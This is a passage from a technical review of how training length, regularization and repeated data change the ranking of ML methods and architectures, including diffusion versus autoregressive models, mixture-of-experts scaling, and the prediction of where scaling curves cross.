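Everett and Qiu set c to 8√f, where f is the Chinchilla multiple. Between 1x and 16x, c rises from 8 to 32, but the number of steps rises 16-fold, so each step decays the weights by a quarter as much. On their 51-million-parameter model, the memory lengthens from about 240 steps to about 970, but shrinks from 12.5% of the run to about 3%. A value of c carried from 1x to 16x is therefore four times too small, while a value of λ carried over at the same learning rate is four times too large.

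The next table applies the rule to one of Semenov and colleagues' main setups, a 124-million-parameter model trained with batches of 131,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001. The midpoint between 0.1 and 0.5 on a logarithmic scale is about 0.22, so 0.5 should do better when the predicted value is above that and 0.1 when it is below.

| Tokens (billions) | Steps | c from the rule | Equivalent λ | Better λ in the ablation |
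|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,000 | 5.2 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| 2.1 | 16,000 | 7.4 | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| 4.2 | 32,000 | 10.4 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 6.3 | 48,000 | 12.7 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 8.4 | 64,000 | 14.7 | 0.23 | 0.5 |
| 16.8 | 128,000 | 20.8 | 0.16 | 0.1 |

The rule predicts the change at about 9 billion tokens, which fits the ablation. The match is this close partly by luck, because Everett and Qiu fitted one approximate rule to four optimizers on a smaller model, and the ablation included only two values above zero. But the two papers' results clearly agree on the direction.

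Two studies support the square root. Everett and Qiu searched for the best learning rate and c together at several training lengths and found that c grew as f to the power 0.527. An earlier study of AdamW by Bergsma and colleagues (2025) had found the same exponent.

Under this rule, λ doesn't need to change if the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the run's length, as several of the earlier results suggest it should. The changes in η and S then cancel the growth of c. This may help explain why Wen and colleagues found that most optimizers did not need a new weight decay for each length. For all but AdamW and Adam-mini (a version of AdamW that uses less memory), a single value gave a loss within 0.0064 of the best in all six settings where they tuned every hyperparameter. Wen and colleagues retuned the learning rate each time, whereas Semenov and colleagues held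 it constant in their ablation, so any adjustment for length had to be made through λ.

### Weight decay that weakens during a run

Longer runs do better with a longer memory, so lengthening the memory during a run might also help. Everett and Qiu tested this with a schedule from earlier work on ADANA, in which the decay falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the step number. In one experiment, they compared this schedule with a constant decay that produced the same total shrinkage, so the two runs differed only in when the shrinkage happened.

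The weakening weight decay lowered AdamW's final loss at 8x by 0.032 when the learning rate fell to 10% of its peak, but by only 0.001 when the rate fell to zero. In both cases an advantage built up during the run, but the cooldown to zero removed most of it.

Everett and Qiu then searched for the best learning rate and decay strength separately for each schedule and length. Constant decay worked best at 1x for AdamW, ADANA and Muon. On the longest runs, the weakening schedule was competitive or better for ADANA and Soap. So the order of the two schedules appears to reverse for ADANA even with retuning, although they ran each setting only once.

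### ResNet-200 and the cost of training for longer

When a model sees the same examples many times, it can fit their accidental details as well as the patterns that carry over to new ones. This is called overfitting, and the training loss keeps falling while the validation loss levels off or rises. Regularizers, such as weight decay, are changes to training that reduce overfitting.

Researchers have long trained image classifiers for many epochs. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) improved the training of ResNet-200, a 200-layer classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They added one change at a time and reported the average accuracy of two runs after each change.

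| Change, added to those above it | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, 90 epochs | 79.0% | – |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | 79.3% | +0.3 |
| 350 epochs instead of 90 | 78.8% | −0.5 |
| Averaging the parameters over recent steps | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Label smoothing (asking for slightly less than full confidence in the right label) | 80.4% | +1.3 |
| Stochastic depth (skipping random layers) | 80.6% | +0.2 |
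| RandAugment (distorting the images at random) | 81.0% | +0.4 |
| Dropout (removing random values before the final layer) | 80.7% | −0.3 |
| Weaker weight decay | 82.2% | +1.5 |

Training almost four times as long made the unregularized network worse. Bello and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting and say that 350 epochs help only once the regularizers are in place. The table does not include the full recipe at 90 epochs, so we can't tell how much of the final 82.2% comes from the longer training. The gain from each change also depends on the changes made before it.

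Dropout lowered accuracy here because it and weight decay together limited the network too much. A researcher testing one change at a time might have removed dropout, even though it can help when weight decay is weaker. Bello and colleagues tested dropout at two strengths of weight decay on the smaller ResNet-50, alongside label smoothing and RandAugment. Dropout reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 82.2% with a weight decay of 0.0001, but raised it from 82.3% to 82.7% with 0.00004.

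The best weight decay also changed with the other regularizers. ResNet-200 did better at the higher value by 0.8 points when no other regularizers were used, but better at the lower value by 0.2 points when all of them were. Training length was the same throughout, so reusing an old weight decay can reverse a ranking even without a longer run. This is a particular risk in long runs over repeated data, because researchers tend to add regularizers there.

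### Diffusion and autoregressive language models

Most language models are autoregressive: they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion language model instead learns to fill in gaps. During training, a random share of the tokens, between 0 and 100%, is hidden, and the model predicts them from the visible text on both sides. To write, the model starts with every token hidden and fills in the text over several rounds.

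Earlier studies found that, in single-pass training, diffusion models needed up to 16 times as much compute as autoregressive models to reach the same loss. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked whether autoregressive models would still do better if both kinds trained repeatedly on a small dataset. They trained 100 models of each kind, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million tokens of web text for up to 800 epochs.

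After one epoch on 100 million tokens, the autoregressive model had a loss of 7.07 and the diffusion model 10.65. With longer training, autoregressive models overfitted, while diffusion models showed no sign of overfitting. The best autoregressive loss was 3.71, after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion loss was 3.55, after 500. The ranking therefore reversed even with the best stopping point for each kind of model.

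The single-epoch comparison has limited value because one pass, with batches of about 524,000 tokens, took only about 190 steps. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.82, so the diffusion model had learned almost nothing by then. The evidence that diffusion models learn more slowly from fresh text comes mainly from the earlier, larger studies.

Prabhudesai and colleagues describe the falling value of repeated text with a formula from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. If a model reads U different tokens for E epochs, its training is worth

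D′ = U · [1 + R · (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))]

fresh tokens. R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. The fits gave an R of about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion models. Fifty epochs are then worth about 26 epochs of fresh text for an autoregressive model and about 48 for a diffusion model. However many epochs follow, the autoregressive total can never exceed 32.

The formula cannot predict a rise in loss, because D′ can level off but never fall. This matters for reversals, since the measured loss of the autoregressive models did rise. The formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the diffusion losses but only 76% in the autoregressive ones, and Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains the difference.

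They also estimated that the compute that diffusion needs to catch up grows as U to the power 2.174. Doubling the dataset therefore raises it about 4.5-fold, and a tenfold increase raises it about 150-fold. This explains why the crossing is hard to see in ordinary pretraining, where data are plentiful.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found similar crossings at a larger scale in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens in total, drawn from datasets with as few as 0.5 billion unique tokens. With 0.5 to 1.5 billion unique tokens, diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones during the run, and did so later when there was more unique data. With larger datasets, the crossing mostly lay beyond the end of the run. The crossing came earlier for larger models, because the autoregressive models had already learned what they could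 from the data and extra parameters mainly made them overfit.

### The role of an under-regularized baseline

Both teams gave the two kinds of model the same settings, taken from work on autoregressive models, and reasoned that this would, if anything, favour the autoregressive models. But the weight decay they used, λ = 0.1, is a standard value for training on plentiful data, and autoregressive models needed much more protection against overfitting over dozens of passes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* had already found that these models need far stronger weight decay when data are scarce.

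In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with strong weight decay on both sides. The table gives the validation losses of their 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million unique tokens.

| Recipe | Autoregressive | Diffusion | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 | Diffusion, by 0.28 |
| Strong weight decay | 3.42 | 3.48 | Autoregressive, by 0.06 |

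The stronger recipe improved the autoregressive model by 0.46 and the diffusion model by 0.12. Xu and colleagues found that the two kinds of model were also close at 140 and 664 million parameters, and they conclude that weak regularization of the autoregressive baseline explains most of the earlier gap. They cite a 2025 study in which Gao and colleagues similarly made a 0.6-billion-parameter autoregressive model competitive with diffusion by raising the weight decay to 0.5 and adding dropout.

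The 0.06 gap in the second row does not show that autoregressive models are better, because a diffusion model's loss is only an upper limit on its true value, so the real gap could be smaller or reversed. The tuning also favored the autoregressive model. Xu and colleagues searched for its best learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs, then used the same weight decay for the diffusion model and left its other settings unchanged. However, their choice of which losses to compare favored the diffusion model, since they took its best loss from any epoch but the autoregressive model's loss at the final step.

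Diffusion does catch up over many passes, starting far behind and ending close. The claim that it then wins by a wide margin no longer has good support at this scale. Xu and colleagues report that the larger runs by Ni and colleagues, including a comparison of 1.7-billion-parameter coding models on 10 billion tokens of Python, also used the standard weight decay. Repeating those runs with a retuned baseline would show whether the result extends to more data.

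Prabhudesai and colleagues concluded that a key reason diffusion models resist overfitting is that they learn from text in many different token orders. Training an autoregressive model on 16 token orders brought it close to diffusion, whereas hiding some input tokens or dropping some of the connections between them did not lower the validation loss. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to the inputs or parameters helped autoregressive models but did not close the gap with diffusion.

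Xu and colleagues found that masking helped when they kept the normal training loss and the strong weight decay, and added a second loss on a partly hidden copy of each text. This lowered the loss in every matched pair of runs, across all model sizes and five random seeds. The gain grew from about 0.006 at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Masking therefore adds a benefit beyond that of weight decay, but one much smaller than the 0.28 by which diffusion seemed to lead. It also requires two passes through the network for each batch, so it suits projects that are short of text rather than compute.

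Every dataset in Xu and colleagues' main grid, from 100 to 400 million tokens, needed a λ far above 0.1. A short test with a single pass over the data does not show this, because the model has not yet had time to overfit.

### Late overfitting and ensembles

The number of passes before overfitting starts varies between language models. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained autoregressive models on repeated passes over 10 to 100 million tokens. At a fixed model size, the validation loss was lowest after about 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Larger models reached their lowest loss in fewer epochs. A large model that leads a smaller one after ten epochs could therefore lose its lead after thirty, unless the researchers stop each model at its own best point.

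Yang and colleagues found that the late rise was smaller when they trained several models separately on the same text and averaged the scores that each gave to the possible next tokens. Four models averaged this way had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width that used the same compute.

Their theory explains this with a much simpler system, a linear model on random features that learns from the same examples over and over. If E models are averaged, the expected squared error is

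error = K + (V − K) / E

V is the expected squared error of one model. K is the expected product of the errors that two separate models make on the same input, which measures the mistakes they share. When the number of parameters equals the number of training examples, V eventually grows with the square root of training time while K stays bounded. V's late growth comes from mistakes that differ between models, and averaging four models cuts their contribution to the squared error to a quarter.

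Averaging can also change how long the models should train. In one version of the theory, the best stopping time grows in proportion to the number of models. In another, eight times as many models should train four times as long. In a third, the best stopping time stays within a fixed limit. In the first two versions, a researcher who stops an ensemble at the best time for a single model will underestimate how well the ensemble can perform.

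The theory's main results assume labels without random errors, and the growth of V is specific to models with as many parameters as examples. Yang and colleagues also leave weight decay out of these equations. Their language-model experiments support the broad prediction that averaging reduces the rise and delays the best stopping point, but not the exact growth rates.

### Data filters and training length

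Repetition also affects the choice of training data. A strict filter keeps only the best examples, so a long run must repeat them many times. A looser filter keeps more examples, but their average quality is lower. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), Goyal and colleagues compared these choices for models trained on web images and captions. Strict filtering worked best for short runs, but the selected examples lost their value with repetition, so longer runs did better with more data of lower quality.

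The formula for repeated text shows how the order can change. Suppose a strict filter keeps 100 million tokens, a loose filter keeps 500 million, and each token from the strict filter is worth two from the loose one. The factor of two is invented. R is 31, as in the autoregressive fits.

| Training tokens | Strict filter: epochs | Strict filter: value (billions of fresh tokens) | Loose filter: epochs | Loose filter: value (billions of fresh tokens) |
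|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 20 | 3.0 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 billion | 50 | 5.1 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 6.1 | 20 | 7.6 |

The strict filter is well ahead at 2 billion tokens but behind at 10 billion. Retuning the short run would not reveal this reversal, because the strict filter really is better at 2 billion tokens. With diffusion's R of 500, however, the strict filter would still be ahead at 10 billion tokens, by 18.2 to 9.8, so a recipe that makes repetition less harmful should favour stricter filters.

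The choice of measure can also change the ranking of datasets. Ni and colleagues trained models for 96 epochs on low-, medium- and high-quality samples of a billion tokens each. Better data clearly improved benchmark results for both kinds of model, yet the medium-quality sample gave the lowest validation loss. They also found that benchmark results did not always worsen when validation loss rose. As a model grows overconfident, its confident mistakes raise the loss sharply, even if it still ranks the right answer first as often as before.

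## Architecture comparisons at different training lengths

Repeated data can also change which network architecture performs best. Early in training, the architecture that is easiest to optimize tends to perform best. Later, performance depends more on how much the network can represent and, if the data repeat, on how badly it overfits.

For fresh data, Hoffmann and colleagues described the final loss of a model with N parameters after D tokens as

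L = c + a / N^α + b / D^β

Here c is the lowest loss any model could reach on the text. The second term depends on the size of the model and stays fixed during training, while the third shrinks as training continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that network A has a size term of 0.60 and network B has one of 0.50, but B's training term is always 20% larger than A's. A has the lower loss until its training term falls to 0.50, and B has the lower loss after that. The formula leaves out overfitting, which can also cause an early leader to fall behind.

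### Wide and deep image classifiers

Bello and colleagues, whose ResNet-200 recipe needed stronger regularization for long training, also tested whether it is better to make a ResNet deeper, with more layers, or wider, with more features computed in each layer. They started from a 101-layer network of normal width, then deepened it to 200, 300 and 400 layers or widened it by factors of 1.5 and 2. They compared accuracy with processing time on Google's TPU chips at four image resolutions, from 128 to 320 pixels on each side.

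After 10 epochs, the wider networks gave the best accuracy for their speed. After 100 epochs, whether wider or deeper networks did better depended on the resolution. After 350 epochs, the deeper networks were well ahead at every resolution, and widening sometimes lowered accuracy.

Bello and colleagues suspect that wide networks overfit more because they have more parameters. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples its parameters, because its inputs and outputs both double, while doubling the number of layers at most doubles the network's total. The team did not test this explanation separately, but they did adjust the regularization for each model, so a badly regularized baseline is a less likely cause here than in the comparison of diffusion and autoregressive models.

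The number of passes over the data seems to matter more than the total amount of training. The 350-epoch runs processed about 420 million images, counting repeats. Bello and colleagues point out that other groups chose wide networks for training on much larger collections, for example for about 40 epochs on 300 million images. That is about 12 billion images, nearly 30 times as many, but each image is used only about 40 times instead of 350. This is weak support, because those groups may have chosen wide networks even if deep ones would have done as well or better.

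A larger search by the same team covered widths from 0.25 to 2 times normal, depths from 26 to 400 layers and resolutions from 128 to 448 pixels. Every run lasted 350 epochs, so the search cannot show how the ranking changes with training length. Large networks needing the same computation per image can differ a lot in accuracy, depending on their width, depth and resolution.

Comparisons of architectures can also reflect differences in training recipes. An improved recipe raised ResNet-200's accuracy by 3.2 points, and two common architecture changes then added 1.2, bringing it to 83.4%. A new architecture trained with a modern recipe can therefore beat an older network's published score without being better itself.

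### Selection bias in architecture search

Neural architecture search software generates many candidate networks, trains each one briefly and keeps the most promising. If short runs favour networks that learn quickly, this bias affects the choice thousands of times. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-Based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) examines the cells designed by five well-known searches: NASNet, AmoebaNet, ENAS, DARTS and SNAS. A cell is a small group of connected operations that a full network repeats many times.

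The winning cells were nearly as wide and shallow as the rules of the search allowed. In a wide, shallow cell, most operations sit side by side and take the cell's inputs directly, while in a narrow, deep one they form a chain. AmoebaNet's search evaluated candidates after only a few epochs. DARTS and ENAS adjusted the architecture and the parameters at the same time, so no candidate was close to fully trained when it was evaluated.

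Shu and colleagues tested whether a cell's shape explained how fast it learned by keeping its operations and rewiring its connections at random. The original DARTS cell learned fastest and most steadily, and its variants learned more slowly as they became narrower and deeper. At ten times the normal learning rate, one of the deeper variants failed to learn. Replacing the operations at random while keeping the connections hardly changed the speed.

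They trace the difference to how gradients pass through the cell. When operations are chained, the gradient for one is multiplied by the weights of others, which doesn't happen when they run in parallel. For a simplified cell without nonlinear operations, they prove that large weights along the chain can make the gradient noisier and more sensitive to small parameter changes.

Fast learning did not reliably lead to better final accuracy. Shu and colleagues trained 13 rewired variants of each of several cells to convergence, and for every cell except AmoebaNet, some variants beat the original. This is only modest evidence, since the best of 13 similar networks would often beat a single one by luck. In a more direct test, they rewired all five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible. They trained the rewired networks for 600 epochs on CIFAR-10 and its 100-category counterpart, CIFAR-100,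 and for 300 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 categories. The table gives the test error before and after rewiring.

| Cell | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 2.65% → 2.80% | 17.06% → 16.86% | 31.88% → 32.05% |
| AmoebaNet | 2.76% → 2.91% | 17.55% → 17.28% | 32.22% → 33.16% |
| ENAS | 2.64% → 2.76% | 16.67% → 16.04% | 30.68% → 31.36% |
| DARTS | 2.67% → 2.73% | 16.41% → 16.15% | 30.58% → 31.33% |
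| SNAS | 2.88% → 2.69% | 17.78% → 17.20% | 32.40% → 32.61% |

The widest cells were better in all five cases on CIFAR-100, one on CIFAR-10 and none on Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 differences are at most 19 of 10,000 test images, so noise could explain them. The differences on the other two datasets are larger and consistent in direction within each dataset, which suggests that the best cell shape depends on the task.

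Rewiring increased the parameter count by less than 3%, so these differences have little to do with network size, but widening a ResNet adds many parameters. Wide designs led early in both studies, but extra parameters can explain a late disadvantage only for the ResNets.

Short evaluations plausibly caused the preference for wide cells, but this is an inference, because Shu and colleagues did not repeat any of the searches with full-length training. The preference appears to have done limited harm, since the searched cells still did about as well as or better than most of their random variants.

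### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

An ordinary, or dense, language model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have many alternative versions, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. This lets the model store far more parameters with little extra computation per token. But each expert trains on only part of the text, which might put these models at a disadvantage in short runs.

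Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts and three kinds of router. Experts improved the loss at every size they tried, but the benefit shrank as models grew. They fitted this equation:

log L = a · log N + b · log E + c · log N · log E + d

N is the number of parameters active for each token, and E is the number of experts, adjusted because the trend does not hold exactly when there are very few or very many experts. For the best router, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. With these values, multiplying E by ten lowers the loss by about 8% at 100 million active parameters and 4% at 10 billion, and the benefit disappears at about a trillion. Using unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues calculated that the benefit ends at 937 billion active parameters for this router and at 85 and 83 billion for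 the other two.

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. That is a Chinchilla multiple of more than 400x for a model with 15 million active parameters, but less than 0.01x for one with 937 billion. The prediction therefore concerns very large models that have barely begun to train. They warned that the cutoffs depend heavily on the number of tokens and should rise with longer training. The cutoffs are also sensitive to small differences in the fit. A reported c of 0.009 could be rounded from anything between 0.0085 and 0.0095. With b at −0.108, the lower value puts the cutoff at 5 trillion parameters and the higher one puts it at 230 billion.

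Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the number of tokens from 16 to 130 billion. They ran more than 100 experiments on mixture-of-experts models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters in total, and trained dense models for comparison. They also tried splitting the experts into smaller ones. When they fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to each type, the training terms were

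dense: 26.7 / D^0.127

mixture of experts: 30.8 / D^0.147

The larger numerator puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage when tokens are very scarce, and the larger exponent makes them gain more from each increase in D. Krajewski and colleagues use this difference to explain the earlier prediction. If models grow while the number of tokens stays fixed, all of them eventually become severely undertrained and dense models perform better, but mixture-of-experts models stay ahead if the number of tokens grows with the model. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that a dense model needs 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 operations, and over 40 times as much to match one trained with 10^25.

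The published coefficients do not support the part of this argument about undertrained models. The two training terms are equal at about 1,300 tokens, which is less than a single batch. At 130 billion tokens, the term is 0.72 for mixture-of-experts models and 1.04 for dense ones. Large dense models have a slightly smaller size term than mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters and standard-sized experts, but the difference never exceeds 0.05. The formulas therefore predict that mixture-of-experts models do better at 130 billion tokens, at any model size. Clark and colleagues may have predicted otherwise because they fixed the token count, but the form of their equation could also be the reason.

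The fit does support an advantage that grows with longer training, at least when measured in tokens. The next table applies it to models with standard-sized experts and 100 million active parameters, close to the largest that Krajewski and colleagues trained.

| Tokens | Dense loss | Mixture-of-experts loss | Gap | Token multiplier over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 billion | 3.42 | 3.02 | 0.40 | 16 |
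| 130 billion | 3.11 | 2.76 | 0.34 | 24 |

The gap in loss narrows while the multiplier grows, because the loss curves are flattening. The larger multiplier is an extrapolation, since it implies training the dense model on about 3 trillion tokens. The 40-fold compute saving is a much larger extrapolation. Even the study's largest model, trained for the longest time, would use only about 7 × 10^19 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^25.

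Neither team saw a dense model overtake a mixture-of-experts model as training continued, so their disagreement is between two forecasts. It is unclear how much of that disagreement comes from the fixed training length.

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compares dense models with models that have 4, 16 and 32 experts, trained at lengths that doubled from 0.5 billion tokens to as many as 32 billion, each with its own cooldown. The benefit of experts also depended on the number of languages in the training text. Expanding the text from 12 languages to 200 raised the loss on the original 12, but with 32 experts the increase was 83% smaller than in a dense model with the same number of active parameters and tokens per language. A comparison on English alone could therefore underestimate what experts add to a multilingual model.

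Developers have largely settled on mixture-of-experts models. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, call this the dominant design for frontier language models and list nine examples from 2024 and 2025, including these:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Experts per layer | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 79 billion | 8 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 |
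| Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 384 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 128 | 4 |

The popularity of these models is consistent with the 2022 forecast. All nine have fewer than 83 billion active parameters, the lowest of the three predicted cutoffs, so Clark and colleagues would also have expected them to benefit from experts.

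### Full attention and cheaper alternatives

Attention is the part of a language model that lets each token use information from earlier ones. Full attention covers all the earlier text, which takes a lot of computation for long documents. Hybrid models therefore combine full-attention layers with layers that need less computation. Some of these cover only a fixed number of the most recent tokens (the window), while others, called recurrent layers, compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

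Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, compared a full-attention model with six hybrids. Three hybrids used windows of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, and the other three used different recurrent layers. They trained models with 15 to 104 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary, at six lengths from 5x to 50x. They then fitted a scaling formula to each architecture and used it to predict results at 477 million parameters. They checked these predictions against trained models of that size for only two of the seven architectures, at 5x and 10x.

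The seven architectures had nearly the same predicted validation loss at every training length, so there was no meaningful order to reverse. They differed much more on a measure of how well models use distant parts of long documents. The hybrids with large windows, especially the 2,048-token one, did much worse on this measure in short runs, but the gap shrank with training until all seven were close. Comparing long-document skills after short training would have exaggerated the differences between the architectures.

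Qiao and colleagues found that every hybrid relies almost entirely on its full-attention layers to use distant information. Limiting those layers to about 2,048 tokens in a trained model sharply reduced performance on long documents, while limiting the other layers in the same way made little difference. A large window seems to delay learning because it already contains most of the information needed to predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little training in finding information further back. In the model with a 2,048-token window, the parts that find distant information were still undertrained when their counterparts in the other hybrids had largely formed.

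They then trained three of the architectures at two sizes on about 100 billion tokens and tested them on RULER, a benchmark of long-document tasks. The three were full attention, the 128-token window, and a version of the 128-token window whose full-attention layers receive no information about token positions.

| Parameters, including vocabulary | Chinchilla multiple, excluding vocabulary | Full attention | 128-token window | 128-token window, no positions |
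|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 billion | about 50x | 25.1 | 35.3 | 44.8 |
| 0.66 billion | about 10x | 47.2 | 46.1 | 52.9 |

The version without positions led at both sizes. The other two changed places, although the one-point difference at the larger size could be noise. Because the larger model was trained on the same number of tokens, it had about a fifth as many tokens per parameter. The change of order could therefore come from model size, relative training length or both.

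Models with similar overall losses can also differ on particular kinds of text. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares two related models with about 7 billion parameters, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. The hybrid had a lower loss on most kinds of token, especially words that carry content, while Olmo 3, the full-attention model, was competitive or better at reusing text from earlier in the passage. Because the comparison covers only finished models, it cannot show whether the hybrid would have led after a shorter run.

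### Gains that grow with scale

An architecture's advantage in small experiments can become much larger later. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how much compute the Transformer and the LSTM needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer is the attention-based design behind most language models, and the LSTM is an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a limited memory forward. After subtracting an estimated minimum loss of 1.9, they found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loss of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

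A small experiment would have picked the right design but greatly underestimated its value. The benefits of many other improvements changed little with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several post-2017 changes from a modern Transformer, including a newer activation function and position encoding, the resulting model needed more compute by a nearly constant factor. The advantage of Adam over SGD was also roughly constant.

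Gundlach and colleagues compared the lowest loss each design reached for a given amount of compute. More compute meant a larger model as well as more tokens, so these results concern scale rather than training length alone. The ResNet comparison changed only the training length.

Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the compute that large models used in 2023 and estimate that progress in algorithms since 2012 had cut the compute needed for a given result about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this reduction came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the adoption of the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The Chinchilla rule replaced an earlier one that favoured larger models and less data. The largest model in their experiments had only 29 million parameters, so these estimates depend heavily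 on the fitted trends.

They also count mixture-of-experts models as a twofold gain regardless of scale, based on other papers. That is far below the 20- to 40-fold saving that Krajewski and colleagues estimated. The two estimates use different baselines and kinds of expert, so it is unclear how much of the larger saving would remain in a direct comparison at the scale of current models.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than their rivals in small experiments and better in large ones. The LSTM comparison comes close to such a case. If its trend also held for easier targets, the LSTM and the Transformer would need equal compute to reach a total loss of about 7.4, and the LSTM would need less to reach higher losses, but this is outside the range of the fit. Better tuning could also change the trend, because researchers have spent years learning how to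 scale Transformers and have published little about scaling LSTMs.

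## Predicting reversals with scaling laws

Comparing two methods at several short training lengths shows how fast each is improving, whereas a comparison at one length shows only which is ahead. If the trailing method is improving faster, a curve fitted to its losses may pass below the leader's curve at a length that nobody has tried. Researchers can use these curves to forecast a reversal they haven't observed, but small errors in the fit can greatly change the forecast.

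### The crossing formula

For a model of fixed size, the final loss after training on D tokens often follows

L(D) = E + A · D^(−α)

E is the loss the model would approach with unlimited fresh text. A is how far the loss is above E at D = 1, and α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as D grows. Each loss should come from a complete run with its own cooldown.

Suppose that two methods have the same floor. Their curves cross where

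A1 · D^(−α1) = A2 · D^(−α2)

Multiplying both sides by D^α2 and dividing by A1 gives D^(α2 − α1) = A2/A1, so the crossing is at

D* = (A2/A1)^(1/(α2 − α1))

The next example uses invented numbers, with D in billions of tokens. Method 1 has A1 = 1.00 and α1 = 0.30, and method 2 has A2 = 1.05 and α2 = 0.32. The table shows each method's distance above the shared floor.

| Tokens (billions) | Method 1 | Method 2 | Lead of method 1 |
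|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.812 | 0.841 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.309 | 0.300 | −0.009 |

Method 1 wins all four comparisons up to 8 billion tokens, but according to the formula, the curves cross at about 11 billion. A team that had fitted both curves to the first four rows would have expected the crossing.

### How small errors move the crossing

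The exponent gap, α2 − α1, is a small number in the denominator of an exponent. The next table gives the crossing point in billions of tokens for several values of the gap and of A2/A1.

| Exponent gap | A2/A1 = 1.04 | A2/A1 = 1.05 | A2/A1 = 1.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.7 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.02 | 7.1 | 11 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 130 | 340 |
| 0.005 | 2,600 | 17,000 | 120,000 |

Ordinary seed noise is enough to cause errors of this size. In the case with a ratio of 1.05 and a gap of 0.01, suppose a team trains both methods for 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens, knows the floor exactly, and fits a straight line to the logarithms. If all eight losses are exact, the forecast reversal is at 130 billion tokens. If method 2's loss at 8 billion tokens is 0.008 too high, the forecast becomes about 200 trillion, and if it is 0.008 too low, the forecast becomes about 24 billion. The losses of repeated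 runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* had a standard deviation of about 0.008.

However, an error in predicting where the curves cross may matter little. With a gap of 0.01, method 2 is ahead by only 0.0025 at a trillion tokens, so choosing method 1 for that run would make little difference. The forecast is least certain when the curves are nearly parallel, which is also when the two methods give similar results.

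### Different floors

If the floors differ, the crossing condition becomes

A1 · D^(−α1) − A2 · D^(−α2) = E2 − E1

This equation usually can't be solved with a simple formula, and it can have two solutions. The method with the lower floor eventually performs better, whatever the exponents. The table shows how small changes in method 2's floor affect the first example, where the exponents differ by 0.02.

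| Floor of method 2 compared with method 1 | Method 2 takes the lead | Method 1 regains it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 lower | 7 billion tokens | Never |
| Equal | 11 billion | Never |
| 0.005 higher | 22 billion | About 130 trillion |
| 0.010 higher | 72 billion | About 2 trillion |
| 0.012 higher | Never | – |

A difference of 0.012 in the floors thus removes the reversal. Nobody can observe a floor directly, and short runs constrain it only weakly, because lowering the floor and the exponent together can leave the curve almost unchanged over a limited range.

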